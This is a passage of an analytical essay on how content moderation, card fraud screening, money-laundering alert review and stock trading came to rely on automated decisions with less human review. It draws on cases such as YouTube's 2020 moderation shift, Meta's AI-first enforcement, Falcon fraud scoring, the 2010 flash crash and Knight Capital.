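Human moderators could never have read everything. Facebook and Instagram users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today. Facebook had 15,000 reviewers in 2019. For a workforce of that size to review even 200 billion items in a quarter, each person would have to get through about five a second throughout an eight-hour day. Most posts need no review, but user reports alone can exceed reviewers' capacity. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes a message in which Facebook told users it couldn't review their report because it had received so many.

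The Christchurch attack showed how little time moderators could have to act. On 15 March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and the first user report arrived 12 minutes after it ended, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* by Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen (2019). In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared. Moderators would have needed about 12,500 hours to watch 30 seconds of each copy.

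Much of this automation was fairly harmless, since people at Facebook had decided once that the video was banned and software applied that decision to every copy it recognised. But users cropped, refilmed and re-edited the footage into more than 800 visually distinct versions, some designed to escape detection. Facebook's classifiers had missed the original broadcast because they had too few examples of such events to learn from. A more sensitive classifier might not have helped. Rosen feared it would flag thousands of video-game streams and bury the real emergency in the reviewers' queue.

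YouTube went further and suspended human review. A reviewer normally watched each flagged video before deciding whether to remove it, but new copies were appearing as often as once a second. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting* reports that Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, and other executives let the software make the final decision immediately. Mohan accepted that this was a "trade-off", because the software also deleted many harmless videos, whose owners then had to appeal. YouTube intended the measure to last only as long as the crisis.

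Laws also set deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to act after an official order. The German law gave platforms more reason to automate judgement, because they had to assess a large number of complaints quickly. Under the EU rule, an official has already judged the content, so the platform mainly needs a person or system ready to act at any hour.

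Human review is also expensive, and it can harm the people who do it. Reviewers, often poorly paid contractors, spend their shifts looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Even EFF, a digital-rights group that considers human moderators indispensable, acknowledges the job's traumatic effects. Sparing people exposure to this material is a benefit of automation that has no close equivalent in share trading or advertising.

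### What happened when the reviewers went home

In March 2020, as covid-19 spread, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some content without human review. The threshold example illustrates its two options. If the platform in the table automatically removes posts that score 80 or more and loses its reviewers, it must either leave up or remove the 6,000 posts a day that score from 60 to 79. Leaving them up keeps 4,200 violations on the platform, and removing them takes down 1,800 allowed posts.

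YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to remove more videos in two areas, violent extremism and child safety, and deliberately accepted lower accuracy there. Removals in those areas more than tripled. To limit the damage to video makers, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned more staff to appeals.

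| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter, reported by March 2025 | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% |

The figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and Google later corrected some of that quarter's appeals data. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the appeals and reinstatements for the first half of 2020, and Google's *Transparency Report* gives them for the later quarter.

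Although about half of the appeals succeeded, reinstated videos made up only 1.4 percent of all removals in the spring of 2020, up from 0.7 percent the quarter before. That share is closer to a minimum error rate, because many owners of wrongly removed videos probably never appealed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, so their owners may have had little to gain by appealing.

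YouTube also chose to remove more borderline videos when it lost reviewers, so the results do not show how accurate the software would have been under its usual settings. They do suggest that reviewers had been keeping many videos flagged by the software from being removed. YouTube says reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in a normal quarter, and removals rose by 5.3 million when most of that checking stopped.

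YouTube partly reversed the change within six months. In September 2020 Mohan told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators, after the software had removed a significant proportion of videos that broke no rules. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the article. YouTube had moderators it could call back, and its published figures on appeals made the errors hard to ignore. Organisations trying to restore human decisions elsewhere have often lacked these advantages. By the mid-2020s YouTube was removing nearly as many videos per quarter as in the spring of 2020, but far fewer appeals succeeded. Better software or a change in who appeals could explain the drop.

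Over the same months, some of Facebook's figures rose and others fell. The table shows how many pieces of content Facebook and Instagram acted on, mostly by removing them.

| Platform and category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
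| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |

Facebook attributes the fall in the two Instagram categories to the shortage of reviewers (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). Reviewers made many of the decisions in those categories and also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical images. Hate-speech removals rose because Facebook had expanded its automatic detection in several languages, so that increase is weak evidence about the effect of losing reviewers.

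The Instagram figures are the best evidence that reviewers had been doing work the software could not immediately take over. Facebook's own removals of suicide and self-injury content also fell, from 1.7 million to 911,000, but the 1.7 million was already down from 5 million the quarter before, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Most of that earlier fall came before the reviewers left. By autumn the Instagram figures had recovered, although Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, described review capacity as still reduced. Facebook prioritized the most sensitive content for human review, so it needed enough reviewers for those categories but not its whole former workforce.

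Appeals almost disappeared. EFF found that successful appeals led Instagram to restore 16,200 pieces of content in the first quarter that it had removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. In the second quarter, when users could not appeal, it restored 10. Removals had fallen by only about half, so Instagram was probably leaving many more mistakes uncorrected. YouTube was still checking its removals, so its rising number of reinstatements does not necessarily mean it had a worse record.

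### What the European database counts

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger public record. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the act requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation, and to send a copy without personal data to a European Commission database. Each entry separately records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

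Distinguishing detection from decision is useful because companies' own figures often blur the two. In the later YouTube quarter, software was the first to flag 9.1 million of the 9.5 million removed videos, or 97 percent. That figure does not show how many of them a person watched before YouTube removed them. Android Central treated the equivalent figure for 2019 as the number removed without human involvement, although YouTube says its software normally sent flagged videos to reviewers.

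*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million database entries from a two-month period. In most cases, software both detected the content and made the decision. X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, so any overall percentage mostly reflects the platforms that report the most decisions.

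The categories also don't show how much work people did. A decision counts as partly automated whether a reviewer studied the post for five minutes or approved the software's choice at a glance. The database covers only restrictions, so it has no entry for a post that software decided to leave up. The Act also exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes from reporting. This includes much of the spam that platforms remove automatically, so the automated share of removals is probably higher than the database shows.

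Platforms classify their own moderation decisions, sometimes inconsistently. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compared 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms with the companies' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. *Automated Transparency* (2024) concludes that compliance remains problematic because the database's structure leaves platforms so much discretion. The database is good evidence that fully automated decisions are common, but weak evidence about which platform relies on them most.

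The Act allows the first decision to be fully automatic, but not the decision on a complaint. Under Article 20, users can complain when a platform restricts their content or leaves up something they reported, and qualified staff must supervise the platform's response. The Act therefore requires exception review, in which people review the cases where someone believes there was a mistake. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if complaints succeed as often as they did at YouTube in 2020.

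The effect of Article 20 depends on how many people complain. Users appealed fewer than 3 percent of YouTube's removals in the spring of 2020 and about 5 percent in the later quarter. At similar rates, at least 19 removals in 20 would never be reviewed by a person under this rule. Article 20 also does not specify how closely staff must look, so a glance might be enough, much as a single keystroke was enough for the options exchanges.

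### Meta's retreat in 2025

In January 2025, Meta reduced automatic enforcement. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, but began to rely more on user reports before acting on lesser ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even two million removals a day would have meant 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day.

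Meta turned off some of its least accurate systems, raised the score at which others removed content, and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March, it reported half as many mistakes in the United States. It was also removing less, so the share of removals that were mistaken may have fallen by less than half. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed the rise partly to more sharing and partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes.

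Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* adds that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful content in January, so the change in enforcement was not the only cause of the drop.

Later in 2025, the company reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything users posted. In the same statement, it said that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Up to 13 percent of Instagram removals could therefore have been wrong, and that rate is more relevant than the 0.1 percent figure to someone whose post was removed.

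Meta showed that a company can reduce automatic removal on a very large scale, but it did so mostly by leaving more content up rather than having people decide more cases. Even a user report does not guarantee that a person will review the content, because Meta lets its software act on reports, or decline to act, when it can analyse the content.

### Replacing the remaining reviewers

Meta was already automating another part of the reviewers' work. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 describes using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This amounts to raising the lower threshold. It gives reviewers more time for difficult cases, but a mistake leaves a harmful post up, with no removal to appeal.

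In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement". Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods in tests. People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account. In one early test, on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as much prohibited content as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

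In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests that year and could save the company billions of dollars annually, according to a Chinese summary by 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). For some types of content, Meta might cut human review by more than 90 percent. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes a much broader claim by applying that figure to staff.

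In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". They said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size, that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

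Both accounts could be accurate. A 13 percent improvement still leaves 87 mistakes for every 100 that people would have made, and the average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Employees can notice such failures but can't easily measure how common they are, and they have reason to resist job cuts. Meta has the measurements, but it chose the tests and benefits from the savings. Accuracy figures for each language, checked by someone outside the company, would do more to settle the dispute than either account.

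TikTok announced similar cuts in July 2026, when it said it would lay off hundreds of moderators as it moved to AI, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*. By November, dismissed workers were fighting the cuts, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that both companies laid off workers in Ireland and Spain and moved some of the work elsewhere. The relocation suggests that cost was also a motive, because better decisions by AI would not explain why the companies gave part of the work to other people.

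## How did fraud screening come to block payments by itself?

Fraud screening came to block payments by itself when banks, which used to send analysts a list of suspicious accounts, began using fraud scores to approve or decline each payment, too quickly for anyone to read the score. Online shops use similar scores, but they can usually hold an order before shipping it, and their staff still check about a fifth of orders by hand. We can therefore compare what happened to human review at banks and shops, which make similar decisions under very different deadlines.

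### A score and a telephone call

In the early 1990s, Mellon Bank's software flagged any credit card account with more than four transactions in a day. This rule could easily flag a customer on holiday and miss a thief who made three large purchases. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that the bank's investigators looked into as many as 1,000 flagged transactions a day and telephoned about 150 cardholders, but found only one fraud a week.

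The bank then installed a neural network made by a company called Nestor. Investigators supplied past genuine and fraudulent transactions, from which the program learned to score each account's risk of fraud. It flagged suspicious accounts, and investigators called the cardholders to ask whether the purchases were theirs. The table shows the results after seven months, with calls per fraud calculated for a seven-day week.

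| Mellon Bank | Old rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged per day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
| Calls to cardholders per day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | 1 a week | 4 a day |
| Calls per fraud found | About 1,050 | About 30 |
| Time an account stayed blocked before an investigator was assigned | 11 days | 2 days |

Better software made the investigators much more useful here. But the system was not purely advisory even then. The last row shows that some customers lost the use of their cards before any investigator had looked at their case, and if the investigators were busy, the account stayed blocked.

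Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described the Mellon system in a 1994 research paper. They tested the network on two months of account activity left out of its training data, and it found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the old rules, with a twentieth of the false alarms. Reilly was a vice president at Nestor, which sold the system, so the evaluation was not independent, but the bank's own figures also show a large improvement.

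The best-known system of this kind was Falcon, from the San Diego company HNC. HNC had earlier worked on neural networks that picked out tanks hidden among trees and boulders. Falcon combined a general model, based on fraud at all of HNC's clients, with a model of each cardholder's own habits. Colonial National Bank told American Banker that Falcon had cut its losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the post by as much as half. By then the system monitored nearly 25 million accounts.

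### From the analyst's list to the till

When somebody pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through a card network, such as Visa's, to the bank that issued the card. The bank's computer checks the card and the available credit, then approves or refuses the payment while the customer waits. A fraud score that arrives after this exchange can only help an analyst stop the next purchase. If the score arrives during the exchange, the bank can refuse the current purchase, but it has no time to phone anyone first.

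HNC introduced Falcon in September 1992, and by the following summer was describing it as a real-time system that estimated the chance of fraud on each authorisation, according to a press release reproduced in *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud* (Strickland, 1993). Visa and HNC also planned to attach a risk score for the merchant to every authorisation request on Visa's network from 1994. A Visa executive said this would help banks make "more informed authorization decisions", but the advice usually went to another computer.

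The calculation now takes 40 to 60 milliseconds, according to FICO's *How Fast Is Card Fraud Detected*. FICO, which acquired HNC in 2002 and sells Falcon, says the software completes 15,000 calculations in that time. As in content moderation, staff set score thresholds in advance. They might set the software to refuse the highest-scoring payments, approve the rest, and open a case for an analyst when an approved payment has a middling score.

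It is hard to say exactly when automatic refusal became common, because each bank could introduce it by changing a setting and could start with only the most suspicious payments. The technology was available by the mid-1990s. In 2005 Visa launched Advanced Authorization, which sends banks a fraud score with the payment request, so the practice was probably widespread by the second half of that decade.

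Refusing payments only at the highest scores would have left Mellon's investigators plenty to do. The bank's fraud manager said that it caught most of its frauds in the lower range of scores. A very high score makes fraud likely, but far more accounts have middling scores, so they can contain more fraud in total. In these cases, banks now often send an automatic message asking the customer to confirm the purchase, so the customer does much of the work of the investigator who used to call. Analysts still set the limits, investigate patterns of fraud, and help customers whose cards have stopped working, but they see most individual payments only after the software has acted.

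### Online shops still check a fifth of their orders

An online shop can check an order again after the bank has approved the card. Before sending a $900 camera, an employee can compare the delivery and billing addresses, look at the customer's earlier orders, or call the number on the form. Shops still do this kind of review, as we would expect if banks stopped reviewing payments in advance because people were too slow.

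The table shows the average share of orders that merchants said they checked by hand, and the share of those orders they then accepted. For the global surveys, the table gives the year of the report, but the fieldwork often took place late in the previous year.

| Year | Region | Checked by hand | Accepted after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | North America | 20% | – |
| 2010 | North America | 17% | Over 70% |
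| 2013 | North America | 27% | – |
| 2015 | North America | 29% | 82% |
| 2016 | North America | 25% | 89% |
| 2019 | Global | About 25% | 88% |
| 2021 | Global | 20% | 83% |
| 2022 | Global | 18% | 88% |
| 2023 | Global | 19% | 85% |
| 2024 | Global | 25% | – |
| 2025 | Global | 23% | 81% |
| 2026 | Global | 21% | 82% |

The North American figures come from CyberSource's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag* (2011) and *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017), and from Digital Commerce 360. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report* (2021), *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022) and *2023 Global Ecommerce Payments And Fraud Report* (2023). The latest figures come from Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025) and the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026).

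Visa has a stake in all of these surveys. It owns CyberSource, which sells automatic fraud screening, and two Visa businesses co-sponsored the 2026 report with the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association. Although the surveys tend to present manual review as a cost to be reduced, they show no steady decline in its use. The share of orders checked by hand rose sharply in North America between 2010 and 2015. Worldwide, it was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2021. North American merchants reported checking 22 percent of orders by hand in the 2026 survey, compared with 20 percent in 2009.

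Small changes in the table mean little because the surveys were not all done the same way. The 2017 report seems to average only the 79 percent of businesses that did any manual review, and counting the rest as zero would reduce its figure from 25 to about 20 percent. The later global reports also label the measure differently from the earlier ones, which may explain part of the jump in 2024. For 2026, the Merchant Risk Council deliberately surveyed more merchants in Europe and Latin America, where manual review had been less common. Applying the new regional mix to the previous year's results accounts for roughly a third of the latest two-point fall.

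These are also averages across merchants, so a small shop counts as much as a huge one. In 2015, merchants with online sales under $5 million checked 41 percent of their orders, and those with sales of at least $100 million checked 8 percent. Suppose that, at those rates, one small shop receives 1,000 orders and one large shop receives 100,000. Their average review rate is 24.5 percent, but people check only 8.3 percent of all the orders. The gap between small and large merchants had nearly disappeared in the 2026 survey, but members of the Merchant Risk Council, most of them large companies, checked only 8 percent by hand. That was up from 3 percent a year earlier, but only about 50 or 60 members answered, so the rise may be due to chance.

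In the 2021, 2022 and 2023 reports, between 60 and 65 percent of merchants said they wanted to reduce or end manual review. Their main reason is probably money. Visa's *Masters of Balance* (2019), a survey of nearly 2,800 fraud specialists, found that a check took an average of 10 minutes at companies that gave equal weight to sales, fraud losses and costs, and 15 minutes at other companies. Staff who reviewed orders took up about 40 percent of fraud budgets. The pressure to cut costs has grown since then, and the share of merchants whose top priority in managing fraud is to minimise costs rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2026.

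CyberSource took the 82 percent acceptance rate in 2015 as a sign that merchants were reviewing more orders than they needed to. That may be right, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to establish it. At $30 an hour, 100 ten-minute checks cost $500. If each fraudulent order would cost the shop $100 in goods, the checks pay for themselves once they stop five frauds, ignoring any genuine orders refused by mistake. Reviewers who accept 82 orders in 100 refuse 18, so they could stop five frauds even if the other 13 refused orders were genuine. To find out how many frauds its reviewers stop, a shop would have to ship some of the orders they wanted to refuse and see how many were fraudulent.

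### Ten seconds to move the money

Bank transfers often used to take until the next working day, which gave a bank some time to examine a suspicious one. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 removed that time for instant transfers in euros. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. The money must arrive within ten seconds at any hour, so a bank cannot spend ten minutes checking a transfer first.

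A bank can still refuse an instant transfer, but software has to make that decision. A doubtful score might once have led to a phone call. Now the bank must either refuse the payment or risk sending money that is very hard to recover, since a thief can forward it within minutes. Some countries let banks hold suspicious payments for longer, which gives people time to review them.

The regulation also moved some checks out of those ten seconds. Banks had been comparing the names on each transfer with lists of people under financial sanctions. Most matches were false alarms, but staff could not clear them in time, so banks rejected many legitimate instant transfers. Under the new rules, banks check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day, which gives staff time to investigate a match. Before the payer confirms a transfer, the bank must also tell them if the recipient's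 name does not match the account number. The payer then decides whether to go ahead and can take as long as they like.

### Who pays when the software is wrong?

Refusing a genuine payment is called a false decline. To see when a bank should risk one, let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the bank's loss if it approves a fraud, and C its loss if it refuses a genuine customer. Refusing the payment is cheaper for the bank when

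p·L > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(L + C)

Suppose a bank would lose $200 if a customer's payment is fraudulent and earn $3 in fees if it is genuine. The bank then saves money by refusing any such payment with more than a 1.5 percent chance of fraud, even though nearly all of those payments are genuine. But refusing a genuine payment also costs the shop $40 in lost profit and the customer, say, $7 worth of trouble. If the bank bore those costs too, it should refuse only payments with more than a 20 percent chance of fraud. Real banks are more lenient than the first calculation implies, partly because an annoyed customer may switch to another card. The shop has less influence over the bank's decision, although in this example it loses the most when a genuine payment is refused.

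Who pays for fraud also affects screening. Out-Law's *Online merchants still rely on manual fraud checks* (2006) describes password systems for online card payments that moved liability for fraud from the shop to the bank. This shift gives a covered shop less reason to check an order and the bank more reason to refuse the payment.

Nobody knows exactly how many false declines occur. In CyberSource's 2017 report, merchants rejected 2.9 percent of North American orders, and those that tried to track their mistakes believed up to a tenth of rejected orders were genuine. CTMfile reports that merchants in the 2024 global survey rejected about 6 percent of orders on suspicion of fraud. If a tenth of those were genuine, merchants wrongly rejected six in every thousand orders. By 2026, about two-thirds of merchants put their false positive rate between 2 and 10 percent, and another 13 percent put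 it higher.

Estimates of how many genuine payments are refused are largely guesses. A missed fraud leads to a complaint from the real cardholder and a bill for the shop, but a genuine customer whose order is refused may just buy elsewhere. Missed frauds are therefore much easier to count than wrongful refusals, and a company that learns only from the frauds it missed will tend to make its screening too strict. It could correct for this by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some fraud to get the data.

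A locked account can do more damage than a refused purchase, because the customer may be unable to pay rent or buy food until somebody reviews the case. The delay harms the customer most, as it did the people automatically accused of welfare fraud in Michigan and Australia. Mellon's customers benefited when the wait for an investigator fell from 11 days to two. A bank that cuts its investigators to save money can lengthen that wait again without changing its software.

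### AI agents and money-laundering alerts

Banks also have to look for money laundering, and people kept making those decisions for much longer. Monitoring software raises an alert when, for instance, a customer makes several cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. An analyst then collects the customer's records and either closes the alert with a written explanation or passes it on for investigation, which may end in a report to the authorities. The main difficulty is the volume of alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless, rather than speed, because no customer is waiting at a till.

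AI agents can now do most of the analyst's work on a routine alert. They gather the records, compare the activity with the customer's history, write the explanation and recommend an outcome. In July 2025 Nasdaq Verafin, which sells financial-crime software to banks, announced "digital workers" for compliance tasks, including the review of sanctions alerts. The agent is still an adviser if an analyst has to approve each closure. But a bank can save far more labour by letting the agent close the simplest alerts alone and having people inspect a sample.

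Mistakes in this arrangement are unusually hard to notice, because a money launderer whose alert is closed will not complain, as a customer whose payment is refused may. Suppose an agent closes 8,000 alerts a month and 40 of them, or 0.5 percent, deserved investigation. If an analyst rechecks 200 closed alerts chosen at random each month and judges every one correctly, there is still about a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of finding none of the 40. Sampling more heavily from risky customers, or adding alerts already known to be suspicious, would give a better test for the same effort.

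Regulators have generally encouraged banks to try AI for this work while holding them responsible for the results. In a joint statement in December 2018, US banking regulators and the Treasury's financial-crime unit told banks that a failed pilot project would not in itself bring criticism. They added that if a new AI system found suspicious activity that the old process had missed, they would not automatically treat the old process as deficient. Without that assurance, a bank might avoid comparing its analysts with the software for fear of what the comparison would show. In 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority went further and asked banks to study whether it was feasible to use AI to monitor suspicious activity.

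The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use AI in these decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank refuses or drops a customer, or changes how closely it examines one. The rule protects customers from being wrongly shut out, in line with wider European law on automated decisions. The regulation gives much less guidance on an agent that closes an alert and leaves the customer's account unchanged.

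## After automated systems failed, did people get the decision back?

People got the decision back after two large failures in public benefits, but this took nearly two years in Michigan and more than four in Australia. After two severe failures in US stock trading, regulators relied on automatic limits and left individual orders to software.

| Failure | What software did without approval | How long it ran | What came afterwards |
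|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Set the pace of a $4.1 billion sale | 13 minutes, until an automatic pause | Automatic price limits and pauses |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges | 45 minutes | A fine for lacking automatic limits |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–15 | Accused benefit claimants of fraud and collected the money | About 22 months | Employees decide fraud cases |
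| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–19 | Calculated debts from average incomes | More than four years | An end to debts based on averages alone |

All four cases are well known because they went badly wrong and somebody investigated, so they are poor evidence of how often human review returns after a failure. They help explain why it returned in some places and not in others.

### A sale that ignored the price

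On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. E-Minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. People chose to make the sale, but software set the pace, aiming to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

The company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with software. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then and 20 minutes on 6 May, according to the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Human involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the earlier software, unlike the software used on 6 May, took account of price and time.

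Tying the pace of selling to trading volume was dangerous because volume can rise even when nobody new wants to own the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the software's target is to sell 900. If high-frequency firms then start passing contracts back and forth and volume rises to 30,000, the target rises to 2,700. Something similar happened that afternoon. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

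The price fell about 5 percent in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund company's software kept selling for about six more minutes.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened, but it was long enough for some selling pressure to ease and more buyers to appear. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it, and recommended greater use of short automatic pauses. Their early analysis contributed to the official report, so the two accounts are not independent.

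In the market for individual shares, people took over for a while, with poor results. Many dealers' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. Staff had to judge whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Many dealers withdrew, and some traded by hand but could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold. The NYSE's manual fallback, which briefly passed a stock to its designated market maker, had been operating unusually often since about 1 pm.

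With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and do not expect anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40 pm, which left sellers who had sold at half the earlier price with their losses.

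### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

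In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began running the old function. If a customer ordered 500 shares, the server would keep buying past 500 because it no longer counted the shares it had bought.

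In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. The employees' monitoring screen did not display the limit or give a warning, and it could not stop orders.

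Knight's engineers first tried to repair the system by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made things worse by activating the old function on those servers too. They were trying to find the fault while the system was still trading, and Knight had given them no written guidance on when to disconnect it.

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It therefore saw a use for human review of software changes, which are rare enough for someone to examine. It did not suggest that people should approve the orders.

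### Automatic brakes

Knight had broken a rule that already required automatic limits. The SEC proposed this "market access rule" in January 2010, before the flash crash, partly because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names with no checks. It adopted the rule that November, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to block orders that look like mistakes or would exceed a preset financial limit. If a customer with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of orders outstanding and tries to buy another $200,000 of shares, the broker's software would normally have to refuse the order. The SEC concluded that effective financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis".

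The SEC's reason was that errors accumulate quickly. A faulty program might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If a supervisor took two minutes to notice, the program would already have sent $720 million of orders. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit, but the SEC refused because a broker's exposure could grow too quickly.

People still set the limits and must review the controls at least once a year, and the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. This kind of review can also become a formality. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the error. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and required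 it to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls.

The flash crash also led exchanges, from June 2010, to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. A single mistaken trade could trigger this pause, so in 2013 regulators began replacing this rule with price bands. If a share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes and has a 5 percent band, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains.

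Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that complex electronic markets needed "an automated and appropriately calibrated way to pause or limit trading", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). A five-minute pause gives people time to check their data, withdraw orders or turn off a faulty program. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, also asks highly automated firms about "kill switches", which cut off a malfunctioning system. People can therefore stop all of a system's trading, but they do not have to approve its orders when trading resumes.

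### Fraud findings in Michigan

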